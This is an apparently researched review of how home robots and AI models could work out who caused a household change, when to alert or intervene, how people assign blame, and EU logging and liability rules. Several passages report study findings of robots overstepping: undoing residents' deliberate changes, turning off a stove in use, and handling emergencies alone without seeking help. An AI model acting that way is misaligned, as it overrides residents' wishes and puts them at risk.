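No published test seems to measure how often a method identifies the right cause of a change when the robot, people, pets and ongoing processes are all candidates. Several tests cover part of the problem.

*MARPLE* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) most closely resembles this problem. It simulates two agents doing chores in a home made of grid squares and tests methods on questions such as "Who turned on the laundry?" Each method receives the evidence step by step and is scored on how early it identifies the agent responsible. The table shows what fraction of the evidence each method needed to reach an accuracy of 0.8, where guessing would give 0.5.

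| Method | Homes seen in training | New homes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Simulation with vision, sound and language | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Simulation with vision only | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The simulation methods learn how each agent usually behaves, then simulate the scene forward 100 times for each suspect and count how often the change occurs. The best version also receives a sentence describing what each agent intends to do next, which wouldn't be available in a real household. GPT-4 relied too heavily on where the agents were and what they were carrying. In the laundry and shower scenarios, where the agent responsible carries nothing at the decisive moment, it was still not reliably correct at the end. The GPT-4 version dates from 2023, so current models would probably do much better. The human results come from only two experts.

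The simulation's method of turning counts into probabilities can also make them poorly calibrated. If the change occurs in 60% of the runs for one agent and 20% for the other, a simple ratio gives the first agent a probability of 75%, but Jin and colleagues' formula exaggerates the difference and gives 88%. If the change occurs in none of the runs, the formula gives each agent 50%, although the natural conclusion would be that something else caused it.

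*MARPLE* guarantees that only one of the two agents could have caused the change, and it doesn't allow a pet, an ongoing process or "unknown" as an answer. The method also has to predict which agent is about to act, and the problem becomes trivial once it sees the act. By contrast, a post-task check can use a record of the whole afternoon, but that record has gaps.

*What went wrong?* (Altan and Sariel, 2020) includes a robot among the causes. Baxter, a real two-armed robot, pushed objects, picked them up and built towers in 120 scenarios. In 49, a person took the target object away, in 39 the tower collapsed because the robot had stacked the blocks badly, and in the rest somebody moved the object elsewhere. A neural network identified the type of failure from the robot's camera, microphone and gripper sensor data, with a classification rate of 0.94.

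This result may not show that the network can attribute changes, because each type of cause had its own visible effect. A missing object always meant that a person had taken it, and a fallen tower always meant that the robot had built it badly. The network could therefore do well by recognising what had happened, without working out whether a person or the robot had caused it.

The study contains a good example of a delayed cause. The robot places a second block off-centre and nothing happens, but when it adds a third block, the tower falls. The mistake was in placing the second block, so a method for finding the cause has to search the whole sequence of actions.

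### Can vision-language models do it?

In *CausalVLBench*, Komanduri, Bhaila and Wu (2025) gave vision-language models pairs of images from before and after a change and asked which part of the scene changed first. In one set of images, the candidates were a robot arm and three coloured lights, which can affect one another. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

| Model | No examples | Two examples | Eight examples |
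|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 72.9% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 32.1% | 32.5% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.5% | 43.1% | 66.1% |

A model that understood the scene shouldn't drop from 73% to nothing because it has seen worked examples, and 10.5% is well below guessing. Both results suggest that the models were often biased towards an answer that had little to do with the images. These models are now old. The task was also simpler than explaining a change in a kitchen, since the models received a description of what affects what, and every change started with one of the listed candidates.

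Models seem to identify causes better when the time of the event has already been narrowed down. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) asked them to name what had disturbed a flying or wheeled robot. Asking every four seconds during a 40-second run produced 30 to 40 possible hazards, only one of them the real cause, so fewer than 5% of the answers were right. When the system first located the moment of the disturbance and asked only about that moment, 82.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers were correct. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.96 on a measure that would be 1 if the true cause always came first in the model's list. These disturbances happened to the robot itself, so the result applies only loosely to changes in a home. Still, it supports narrowing the time of the pot's fall to seven minutes before asking a model what caused it.

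Two other tests take the actor as given. *Inferring Past Human Actions in Homes with Abductive Reasoning* (2022) has models infer which human actions led to the scene in a picture, so a person is always responsible. *ENACT* (2025) has models put a shuffled list of actions in order using images of their effects. The models did worse than people, and the gap widened with longer sequences, but there was never more than one possible actor. In *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026), language models investigate crimes in a simulated city. They have to find the suspects in the records rather than choose from a list, which is closer to what an "unknown" cause requires.

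### What a proper test would need

A test of attribution would have to produce the same visible change from several causes. In separate trials, a pot should fall because of the robot's elbow, a person's sleeve, a cat or a sloping windowsill, and look much the same afterwards. Otherwise a method can succeed by linking each effect to its usual cause, as Altan and Sariel's network could.

The organisers would need hidden cameras or a simulator to establish the true cause. The method under test would receive only the evidence available in a real check, such as two scans, an action log with realistic omissions and a few sensor events. Some changes should have two causes, and some should have a cause that isn't on the method's list, so that "unknown" is the right answer. Jin and colleagues' simulator could probably include both a robot and a cat, since it supports more than two agents, but the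 agents can't yet interact, so it couldn't simulate a change that happens because the robot startles the cat.

The score should cover the probabilities as well as the top answer. A check is calibrated if the causes it gives a probability of about 60% turn out to be true about 60% of the time. Testing this takes a lot of data. With 50 such changes, a perfectly calibrated check could easily be right anywhere from 46% to 74% of the time by chance, and with 400 the range is still 55% to 65%.

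The homes used for the test should also differ from those used to set the rates, since the plant pot's numbers are useless in a household without a cat. *CATWAY* (2026), which calibrates a language model's confidence about whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse, shows how to do this. It tests the model on household instructions similar to those used for calibration, but also on two new types of robot work and on a set of instructions that other researchers wrote and labelled.

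The test should count wrongly clearing the robot and wrongly blaming it as separate errors. If the robot causes only 8% of the changes, a method that always clears it will be right 92% of the time but miss every change it did cause.

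## What should the robot do about a hazard whose cause is uncertain?

A kitchen burner was off at 13:58 and is lit at 14:32. Suppose the check estimates a 10% chance that the robot lit it. A developer who wants the check to find side effects might have it report only changes that the robot had more than a 50% chance of causing. Leaving the knife on the table out of the report does no harm. But this filter also leaves out the lit burner, so the burner is treated as needing no action because the robot probably didn't light it, even though nobody has decided that it is safe.

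*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists four especially important safety risks, one of which is a hazard that persists after the robot finishes its task. Filtering hazards by cause makes this risk worse because it hides the hazard from the people who could deal with it.

### When the robot treats every change as its own

The opposite error is to assume that the robot caused everything on the change list. A robot that then tried to undo its supposed mistakes would return the room to its state in the before scan. It would take the knife from the resident using it and turn the oven back on, because the oven was on at 13:58. This resembles the interference of the agents at the sushi belt, but here it comes from a wrong belief about what caused the changes.

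Some robotics research rewards this kind of reversal. When a person undoes a step, Wang and colleagues count the trial as a success if their robot still completes its original task. If someone takes a lime out of a basket to use it, the robot succeeds by putting it back. Their system succeeded in 61.3% of the real-robot trials in which the person had changed several steps. Similarly, *PRTS* (2026), which presents a general model for controlling robots, tests whether the robot can "recover from failures under frequent human interventions". That aim is reasonable on an assembly line, but a person who moves something at home usually wants it moved.

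There is little direct evidence on how often household robots wrongly undo what residents did. The closest study, *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026), simulated three households in which a robot tidies and fetches without instructions, predicting where residents will want things and moving them there. A language model plays the resident and can accept a move, undo it or take the object somewhere else. The main measure is the number of actions the robot saves the resident, minus the number the resident needs to undo its moves, as a percentage of the actions the resident would have taken alone.

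An earlier method, STREAK, scored −159.9%, meaning it added a net total of about 160 actions for every 100 the resident would have taken without a robot. A language model that only predicted the resident's next moves scored −174.5%. Patel and Chernova's method scored +17.7%, partly because it learns which placements the resident accepts and temporarily avoids repeating one the resident has just rejected. These robots made wrong predictions rather than wrong attributions, so the figures only suggest how much work a robot can create by acting against residents' wishes.

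Wrong labels can also spoil what a robot learns. The robots in Patel and Chernova's study retrained every five days on a record that mixed their own moves with the resident's, and their errors fed back into later predictions. When Patel and Chernova deleted the moves that the resident had rejected, net savings fell by 14.3 percentage points, and the share of the resident's actions that the robot disrupted rose by 19.1 points. They suspect that the deletions made the training data less like the homes where the robot worked. It therefore seems better to keep every move and record who made it.

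A robot that misjudges the cause of a hazard may also fix the wrong thing. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), AI agents revise a robot's program after it fails. In a tool-hanging task, one agent repeatedly attributed the failure to the final reaching movement and edited that part. The program succeeded in only 7% of held-out tests. The robot itself caused these failures, but if a cat breaks a glass, the robot's program may contain no fault, and any edit could make it worse.

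Even with correct labels, training on failures can make a robot perform worse. In *LEAF* (2026), a robot model completed 7 of 31 new tasks within three attempts, but only 2 when its training data also included failed attempts, each marked as a failure.

### Should the robot warn anyone about the burner?

The check also needs the probability that the burner is unattended and dangerous. This depends partly on who lit it, since someone is less likely to be watching a burner that nobody meant to light. All the numbers below are invented.

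| Who lit the burner | Chance | Chance of danger in that case | Contribution to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Cat | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Resident | 80% | 15% | 12% |
| Total | 100% | | 30% |

Of the 30% chance of danger, 21 percentage points come from cases in which the robot didn't light the burner. A robot that responded only to burners it had lit would therefore miss 70% of the dangerous ones, even if it identified every cause correctly.

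Suppose that ignoring a dangerous burner costs 1,000 units and a needless alert costs 1. Ignoring the burner then has an expected loss of 0.3 × 1,000 = 300. Alerting the resident has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, assuming for now that the resident always responds. In general, if p is the chance of danger, L the loss from ignoring it and c the cost of a needless alert, alerting is better when

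p > c ÷ (L + c)

Here the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. Who lit the burner matters only through its effect on p. If the check showed for certain that the resident lit it, p would fall to 15%, and the expected loss would still be 150 units for ignoring the burner against 0.85 for an alert.

*CATWAY* uses the same reasoning to decide whether a robot should carry out an instruction. It assigns a loss of 20 units to carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 to refusing a clear one, and 1 to asking an unnecessary question. If the only doubt is whether the instruction is safe, the robot acts without asking only when it is more than 18/19 (about 95%) sure that it is. In tests on household instructions, the average loss was 0.28 units, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler methods, and the system approved none of the 142 unsafe instructions across all its tests. The tests used written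 instructions, so they support the form of the rule but not any particular threshold for burners.

Several recent tests of robots that encounter hazards also leave out who caused the hazards. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds six types of hazard to simulated kitchens, including unattended stoves and phones in sinks, and the robot has to correct the hazard before continuing its chore. The right correction depends only on the type of hazard and the state of the room. In *SayDo* (2026), the safe response to a hazard is to decline the task and tell a person. One of its tasks involves a spill that the robot caused earlier and tests whether the robot stops and reports it. *HomeSafeBench* (2025) has an AI model explore a home and report the hazards it finds.

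A robot can recognise a hazard and still fail to correct it. From images alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, recognised every fire hazard in its sample of *SafetyALFRED* but chose the right correction in only 29.4% of cases. Given a written description of the scene, it chose correctly every time. Across all six types of hazard, it recognised 92.5% of hazards and corrected 60.1%, even with descriptions. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues suspect that the chore competes for the model's attention. A check after the chore might therefore do better.

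### Should it turn the burner off?

Turning off the burner is a separate decision, because the resident may be simmering stock. Suppose someone wants every harmless burner left on, and turning one off causes a loss of 20 units. Suppose also that 95% of residents who are cooking answer an alert within a minute, but only half of those who have left a dangerous burner on do, since the others are asleep or out.

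| Response | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 300 |
| Alert only | 151 |
| Turn it off at once | 14 |
| Alert, then turn it off if nobody answers within a minute | 1.4 |

The last response does best because getting no answer raises the chance of danger from 30% to 81%, so the robot can then turn off the burner with little risk of spoiling anyone's stock. These figures assume that nothing bad happens during the minute's wait.

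The smoke-alarm tasks in *HomeLoop* also separate the decision to message the resident from the decision to turn off the stove. The robot has to message the resident unless the sensor is faulty, even when it should leave the stove on.

The household also has to decide what the robot is allowed to do. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* recommends that safety rules specify both the hazards and the robot's authority to act. One household might let the robot turn off any burner that nobody says they are using, while another might never want it to touch the stove.

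### Where the cause matters

The robot should therefore decide whether to warn people based on how dangerous the hazard is. The cause matters for deciding whether to reverse the change, who should repair what, and what the robot should learn.

When the robot decides whether to reverse a change, the cause is mainly a clue to whether anyone wants the change. If the log shows that the robot's forearm turned a burner knob, turning it back does almost no harm. If the resident turned it, the robot should normally ask first, unless the danger is serious enough. If a pan of oil is about to ignite, for example, the robot should turn off the burner no matter who lit it.

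The right fix also depends on the cause. If the robot bumped the knob, its maker should change how the arm moves near the stove, but if the cat did it, a knob cover would help more. Wrongly blaming the robot could send a technician to a machine that works properly while the cat can still reach the stove.

If the robot's maker will use the check's results for learning, the check should record a 10% chance that the robot caused a hazard as 10%, instead of rounding it down to "not the robot". Suppose a maker receives reports of 50 lit burners from different homes, each with a 10% chance that the robot was the cause. If those probabilities are accurate, its robots lit about five of the burners, which is a good reason to examine how the robots move near knobs. A filter that kept only reports with at least a 50% chance would have discarded all 50. The maker would still need to find out which burners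 the robots lit before retraining them on those cases.

### Too many warnings

With a threshold of 0.1%, a robot would warn residents about almost anything, and current models already tend to report hazards that aren't there. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tested eleven models on scenes with no added hazard, and nearly all of them reported a hazard more than half the time. ElMallah and colleagues cite a test called SmartBench in which Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 78% of normal smart-home logs as abnormal.

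Residents who receive many needless alerts will stop reading them, which is a serious objection to counting each one as 1 unit of harm. If the true harm is 50 units once we include the damage to later warnings, the threshold rises to 50 ÷ 1,050, or about 5%. The burner, at 30%, is still well above the threshold, but a slightly displaced chair is below it.

The robot can also look more closely before it sends a warning. When ElMallah and colleagues removed the images and left only labels for objects and people's postures, GPT-6 Astra called emergency services for a resident who was asleep in bed.

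Less urgent items can wait for a summary, but people differ on when they want to hear from a robot. In *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of robots that ask where household objects belong, one participant enjoyed chatting while tidying, another found the many questions "a bit disruptive", and a third found it easier to answer afterwards. A household could choose when the robot reports everything except urgent hazards.

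### Residents who don't want to be monitored

The robot can warn the resident about a hazard before it knows who caused it. "A burner is on and nobody is in the kitchen" gives the resident enough information to act. "You left the burner on" adds an accusation, which would be wrong 20% of the time given the numbers above. To send the first message, the robot doesn't have to search recordings for who lit the burner. It does need to know whether someone is in the kitchen, and some residents will object even to that.

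People may object more to a robot that changes things without asking. Participants in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026) wanted robotic furniture to ask before it moved or closed a drawer, and to explain what it was about to do and why. They were happier for it to take the initiative when their hands were full.

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot that waits until nobody is at a desk, messages the user, and throws away an empty juice bottle. It leaves the laptop and a charging power bank alone, and sends another message when it has finished. It doesn't wait for a reply to the first message, which is fine for an empty bottle but wouldn't be for someone's stock. To know when the user has left, the robot has to keep watching the desk, and some residents dislike that kind of monitoring.

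### Emergencies with no time to ask

A minute can be too long to wait for an answer. With the burner's numbers, turning it off at once is better than waiting if more than about 4% of dangerous burners would cause harm during that minute. The share is probably higher than that when a pan is already smoking, and lower when nothing is on or near the burner.

A robot often has time to look for the cause of a hazard even when it can't wait for someone to answer a question. In ElMallah and colleagues' simulation, three models looked before acting and took a median of 17 to 25 seconds to act, well within the 170 seconds before the overheating pan ignites. GPT-6 Astra turned off the stove first and identified the resident who was cooking about 15 seconds later. A real robot would be slower, because the simulation pauses while a model thinks. The slowest model's median thinking time was 89 seconds,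 which would still leave time to save the pan.

A burst hose leaves less time, because at 40 litres a minute it reaches the benchmark's 60-litre limit in 90 seconds. When ElMallah and colleagues replayed the runs with the models' thinking time included, one run that had stayed within the limit exceeded it. The robot should therefore base its waiting time on a forecast of the process rather than always wait one minute.

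In some emergencies, the robot should get help instead of acting alone. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models as household robots in 750 simulated episodes, 100 of them about safety. The most common safety failure was trying to handle an emergency beyond the robot's abilities without seeking help from a responsible adult in the home. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 86% of the safety episodes.

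Making a robot more cautious about intervening doesn't solve the problem. In *HomeLoop*'s main house, Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model that can run on the robot itself, never took a forbidden action in the main tests. But it often failed to act when it should have. The tests in that house called for 20 messages to the emergency services and it sent one, and it let the burst hose run every time. It was also less cautious in other homes. In seven of the eight where ElMallah and colleagues ran the cooking task, it turned off the stove while the resident was using it.

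## When do people blame the robot, and can its records settle the matter?

Residents often decide who broke a glass before any check has finished, based on what they saw, who was at home and what they believe about the robot. Psychologists have studied how people assign blame to robots, but mostly with vignettes, short written stories that tell participants what happened. A resident who finds a broken glass also has to work out what happened, so these results only partly apply.

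### The word "autonomous"

NC State's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?* summarises an experiment by Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan. They had 164 people read about workplace tasks that a person and a robot failed to complete together. Different stories emphasised the role of the person, the robot or the surroundings in the failure. After each story, participants divided the blame among the three.

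Overall, people blamed humans most, then robots, then the surroundings. The robot received almost as much blame as the person when the story described it as autonomous, but almost as little as the surroundings when the story described it as non-autonomous.

Remote operators partly control some home robots. Given this result, if the maker advertises such a robot as autonomous, a resident will probably blame it for a broken glass even when an operator was moving the arm.

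In two of the three experiments in *Hazardous machinery*, people blamed a machine more for the same accident when the description called it an "autonomous robot" rather than a "machine". They also attributed more agency to it, but they blamed the humans responsible for its safe operation about equally in both cases. In Furlough's experiment, by contrast, blame seemed to shift from the person to the robot, possibly because participants had to divide the blame among three candidates, so giving more to the robot left less for the others.

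In *Who is responsible?*, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) contrast Furlough's link between autonomy and blame with an experiment in which people held a partner more responsible when it seemed to have less agency, whether the partner was a human, a computer or a robot.

### Robots, people and companies

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people in the United States one of twelve versions of a story in which "Jarvis" manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Either many people fall seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody does. Participants rated the blame Jarvis deserved from 1 to 7.

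Knowledge had by far the largest effect. Participants blamed Jarvis much more for pollution that Jarvis knew about, whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They even blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suspect that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible.

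The evidence for that last effect is weak. Each version had only about 43 readers, and the difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and was not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078).

Stuart and Kneer also note that their findings conflict with work by Malle and colleagues, who found that people blame robots more than humans for certain decisions that involve accepting harm. Malle and colleagues suggest that people may not accept the same moral justifications from a robot. The findings may differ because deliberately accepting harm, as in Malle and colleagues' stories, is different from taking a risk with fertiliser, as in Stuart and Kneer's.

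If knowledge matters this much, some log entries could change how much a resident blames the robot while adding nothing about what caused the damage. Suppose the log shows that the robot's camera had recognised the glass two seconds before the arm hit it. The arm broke the glass either way, but the entry makes the robot look careless. A post-task check should therefore report separately what the robot had detected and what it caused.

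We also learn little from these experiments about shared accidents, such as when a resident leaves a glass at the edge of the counter and the robot knocks it off. Meier, Wylie and Laham note in *Who's to Blame?* that earlier research had mostly covered a single agent or a person supervising a machine. Much less is known about how people assign blame when a person and a machine act independently and both contribute to the harm.

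### One robot with two names

Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet My Sidekick!*, used a real robot that made mistakes in front of people. The robot was a Stretch 3, which has wheels, a camera for a head and a single arm. They analysed results from 36 people, with an average age of about 23, in three groups of 12:

- The first group met a robot with one character, called Ping.
- The second met the same robot with two characters, Ping and Pong, who shared the whole body.
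- The third met Ping in charge of the head and wheels and Pong in charge of the arm, with a separate speaker at the wrist for Pong.

Moore and colleagues had the robot make planned mistakes in two tasks. In a sorting task, it gave up on one block after two failed grasps and dropped another off the table. In an arranging task, it swept both its own blocks and the participant's off the table.

Everyone in the first group blamed Ping for both tasks. In the sorting task, 8 of the 12 people who met the divided robot blamed only Pong, while 8 of the 12 who met the shared robot blamed both characters. In the arranging task, 7 people in the divided group blamed only Pong and 7 in the shared group blamed both, but the overall difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. Moore and colleagues think the lack of a significant difference is because the sweep involved turning the wheels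 as well as moving the arm. If so, the four people in the divided group who blamed both characters had some reason to do so.

The experiment shows that the way a robot is introduced can shift blame from one part of the robot to another. It doesn't show whether people would blame the robot rather than a cat, because every participant watched the mistakes happen. The questionnaire also let participants choose only either character, both or neither, so they couldn't blame themselves or a slippery table.

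Moore and colleagues suggest that designers could give failure-prone jobs to a small, specialised character so that people keep trusting the rest of the robot. This could mislead residents about what needs repair. If the navigation software parks the robot too close to the counter and the arm then hits a glass, a resident may blame the character that controls the arm when the navigation software is at fault. The same company presumably wrote the software for both, and it would be responsible whichever character residents blamed.

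### Apologies and denials

People also react to how a robot explains its mistakes. Stedtler and Leventi cite research in which people preferred robots that blamed themselves to robots that blamed the person or the team. Some preferences have nothing to do with the mistake. In another study they cite, men preferred apologetic voice assistants with feminine voices to those with masculine voices.

A maker therefore has a commercial reason to build a robot that apologises readily, but such a robot's apologies are poor evidence that it caused the damage. Suppose a robot apologises for 90% of the glasses it breaks and for 60% of the broken glasses it had nothing to do with. An apology then multiplies the odds that the robot broke the glass by only 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which raises a probability of 50% to 60%.

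If a robot's software composes the sentence "I didn't touch the glass" from its action log, the denial adds no evidence beyond the log itself. However confident the voice sounds, the denial is only as trustworthy as the log.

The robot's maker often decides what the log records, how long records last and which of them a customer can see. The maker may also have to pay if the robot broke something. Even an honest maker might send a customer a short summary that leaves out a light contact, or choose a small memory to save money.

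The formula for a missing contact, 1 − d, can include this problem. Here d is again the chance that the log would record a real contact, and u is the chance that the resident would then get to see the entry. Seeing no entry multiplies the odds that the robot did it by

1 − d × u

With d at 0.9, an empty log lowers the probability that the robot was responsible from 50% to about 9% if the resident can read all of the log. If damaging entries reach residents only half the time (u = 0.5), it falls only to about 35%. The resident can rarely know u, which is a good reason to prefer the original records to a summary.

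A log entry that counts against the maker deserves more trust, because the maker has no reason to invent it. A logged contact at the right place and time is therefore much stronger evidence than a denial, even when both come from the same company.

Makers could easily remove some of the doubt by having the robot send the resident's phone a cryptographic fingerprint of the log at the end of each task. This is a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. The resident wouldn't have to read the log unless something went wrong. The fingerprint would reveal later edits to the log, but not contacts the robot never recorded.

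Good records may change people's minds. Stedtler and Leventi cite a study by Monroe and Malle in which participants revised their blame when they received new evidence. Bias could return when people felt less need to justify their judgements, for example when blaming members of another group. A robot may well count as an outsider in an argument between family members.

### Staged accidents with real investigators

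RoboTIPS, a British research project, staged accidents to study how investigators use robot logs and witness accounts together. Volunteers acted out an accident, and investigators who hadn't seen it inspected the scene, interviewed the witnesses and read the robot's data. Because the organisers had written the script, they could check the investigators' conclusions against it.

The first staged accident was an older person's fall at home, beside an assistance robot that didn't call for help. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes the April 2022 pilot, which used a Pepper robot. Only the volunteer playing the injured resident knew the whole plan. The two investigators correctly worked out the robot's role, even though the witnesses were "not always reliable".

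According to the project's website, RoboTIPS (2025), investigators also succeeded in the full version in July 2022. In June 2023, they found the cause of a toy robot dog's misbehaviour in a story that included a software virus. These short accounts don't separate the log's contribution from the witnesses'.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a later case in much more detail. An exoskeleton is a powered frame that a person wears, in this case to help lift boxes. In the story, a warehouse worker called Paul scuffles with his colleague Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says that Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul later carries on working alone, and a box falls on his face.

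The log settled the cause of the second accident. Every reading went to zero when Paul fell, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were correct, since the power cut was planned.

The scuffle is closer to an argument about a broken glass, because two people gave conflicting accounts and nobody else saw it. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which favoured Paul, but it took only one reading a second and could have missed a short push. A fault that day had also stopped the log from recording data from the muscle sensors, so the investigators couldn't be confident, and they never established whether Paul pushed Mike or Mike tripped.

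Even the clear result had a weakness, because all-zero readings can mean that either the robot or the recorder failed. The investigators recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot has power and is working. A household robot's log needs one too, because otherwise the log can look the same whether the robot was idle or the recorder had failed.

The investigators wished they had read the log before the interviews so they could have asked more specific questions. But they warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading, because they record only part of what happened. In a home, an investigator could interview each person twice, first without mentioning the log and then about particular entries.

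Witnesses can also fail to recall what a robot did. For *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (2021), Webb, Dumitru and colleagues interviewed 22 people online in November 2020 about the same fall at home. Each played a neighbour who finds the resident, Rose, on the floor. During the scene, Rose's robot says that it can't connect to the internet, and in some interviews it also moves closer. Immediately afterwards, several participants didn't recall the robot speaking or moving closer, even when the interviewer asked about it.

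Participants saw only drawings and heard a narrator, so they may have paid less attention than they would in a real emergency. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a resident's claim that the robot wasn't doing anything as proof.

### Who would investigate?

According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), a family whose robot may have caused an accident would be "totally reliant on the goodwill of the robot manufacturer" to learn what happened. The paper proposes a team of independent experts in accident investigation, robots and human-robot interaction, plus a manager from the place where the accident happened and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. The engineer would supply data and technical knowledge but would not be in charge.

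They illustrate the method with a fictional investigation of Rose's fall. The team draws a graph of causes and applies the but-for test to each link. It finds two accidents. Rose fell because she climbed on a chair to reach a high cupboard, and the robot had no part in that. The robot then failed to raise the alarm, for several reasons:

- Repeated cleaning with disinfectant had almost certainly damaged its sensors.
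- It had lost its connection to the home's central hub, which relayed data from the other sensors.
- It was too far away to hear Rose.
- Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, which also depended on the hub.

The robot had repeatedly asked aloud for help with its connection, but Rose most likely didn't understand the problem. Saying only that "the robot failed" would be true, but it would make it easy to miss the most useful remedies, such as a backup connection and different cleaning instructions.

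Aviation safety investigators keep their work separate from decisions about blame and compensation so that people can speak openly. Winfield and colleagues want robot accidents investigated as rigorously as air accidents. This separation would be hard to maintain in a private home, where one log may be the main evidence both for repairing the robot and for claiming money from its maker. In 2020, they knew of no public body responsible for investigating robot accidents. Where existing regulators had no authority, they thought the only recourse was to contact the maker.

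A team of five experts makes sense for a serious injury but not for a broken wine glass. For everyday damage, the resident will have to rely on the check, the log and any legal rights they have.

### Safety logs that residents can't demand

In the European Union, machines will soon have to keep some records. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It contains two logging rules:

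- Machines must keep a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload.
- Machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must also record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems, and keep it for one year.

Both records exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, if it makes a reasoned request, that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements. A resident who says the robot broke a glass gets no right to see them. The records might not help much anyway, because a safety system that stops the arm when a person comes close may have made no decision about a glass.

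Many home robots probably fall outside the regulation. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they come under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and a robot with Wi-Fi would normally come under the radio rules. A robot vacuum easily fits this exclusion. A humanoid sold for housework probably does too, but the regulation doesn't define "household appliance", so a maker or an authority could dispute whether it counts as one. The exclusion doesn't cover electrically operated furniture, so a robotic chest of drawers could have logging duties even if a humanoid has none.

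### Claiming compensation for a broken glass

The EU's new liability rules are more useful to the resident. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. National laws put the directive into effect.

It covers injuries and damage to private property, with no minimum value, but not damage to the robot itself. If the maker is outside the EU, the resident can claim from the importer. A contract can't remove these rights, so a clause denying all liability for breakages wouldn't defeat a valid claim.

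The resident has to prove that the glass broke, that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the breakage. A robot is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Showing that the robot's arm hit the glass is not enough, because a robot with no defect might also have hit it if a resident had hidden the glass under a tea towel.

The directive helps with evidence in two ways. First, a resident who sues with enough evidence to make the claim plausible can get a court order requiring the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court can require the maker to present that evidence in an understandable form, which would help a resident given a file of motor readings. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

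A post-task check could help the resident reach that first threshold. Two scans showing a broken glass, along with a video frame of the robot beside it, might well make a claim plausible. But the court can also order the resident to hand over relevant recordings, such as video of the cat on the counter, if the maker shows that it needs them to defend itself.

Second, the court must presume some facts in the resident's favour unless the maker rebuts them.

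| Situation | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The robot was defective | The maker withholds the log for the minute when the glass broke |
| The robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The robot was defective | The gripper lacks a legally required safeguard against dropping objects |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The robot was defective | The arm swings wildly while putting away a plate and hits the glass |
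| The robot is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage | The gripper squeezes too hard and the glass is crushed |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | Experts can't explain the software's decision, but the other evidence points to a defect |

These presumptions do not extend to assuming that the robot touched everything that broke in the room. If the maker withholds the log, the court presumes a defect, but the resident still has to connect that defect to the broken glass. The maker can also respond with evidence of another cause, such as a recording of the cat knocking the glass down.

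The duty to disclose covers only evidence the maker has, and these articles don't require a robot to keep a log. A maker whose robot overwrites its records every 11 minutes might have nothing to disclose. The resident could then invoke the last presumption in the table, but would still need other evidence that a defect or a causal link was likely.

The resident generally has three years to start proceedings after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Many logs could also be deleted long before that deadline, including a safety log kept for one year.

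If a defect in the robot and a careless guest together broke the glass, the guest's action doesn't reduce what the maker owes the resident. But if the resident, or a child for whom the resident is responsible, was partly at fault, the court may reduce the compensation or refuse it. The directive's article on this doesn't mention pets, so a national court might have to decide whether letting a cat onto the counter was the resident's fault.

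Few people will sue over one glass, so the directive will probably matter more after an injury, a flood or a kitchen fire. Makers may still settle smaller complaints with its rules in mind.

The EU's Data Act, adopted in 2023, gives users of connected products a right to obtain the data their use generates without first filing a lawsuit. The right covers data that the company holding it has readily available, with some protection for trade secrets. For a resident, that could include records of the robot's movements and contacts. Residents can't obtain records that no longer exist, so they should ask for the log as soon as the check reports a breakage.
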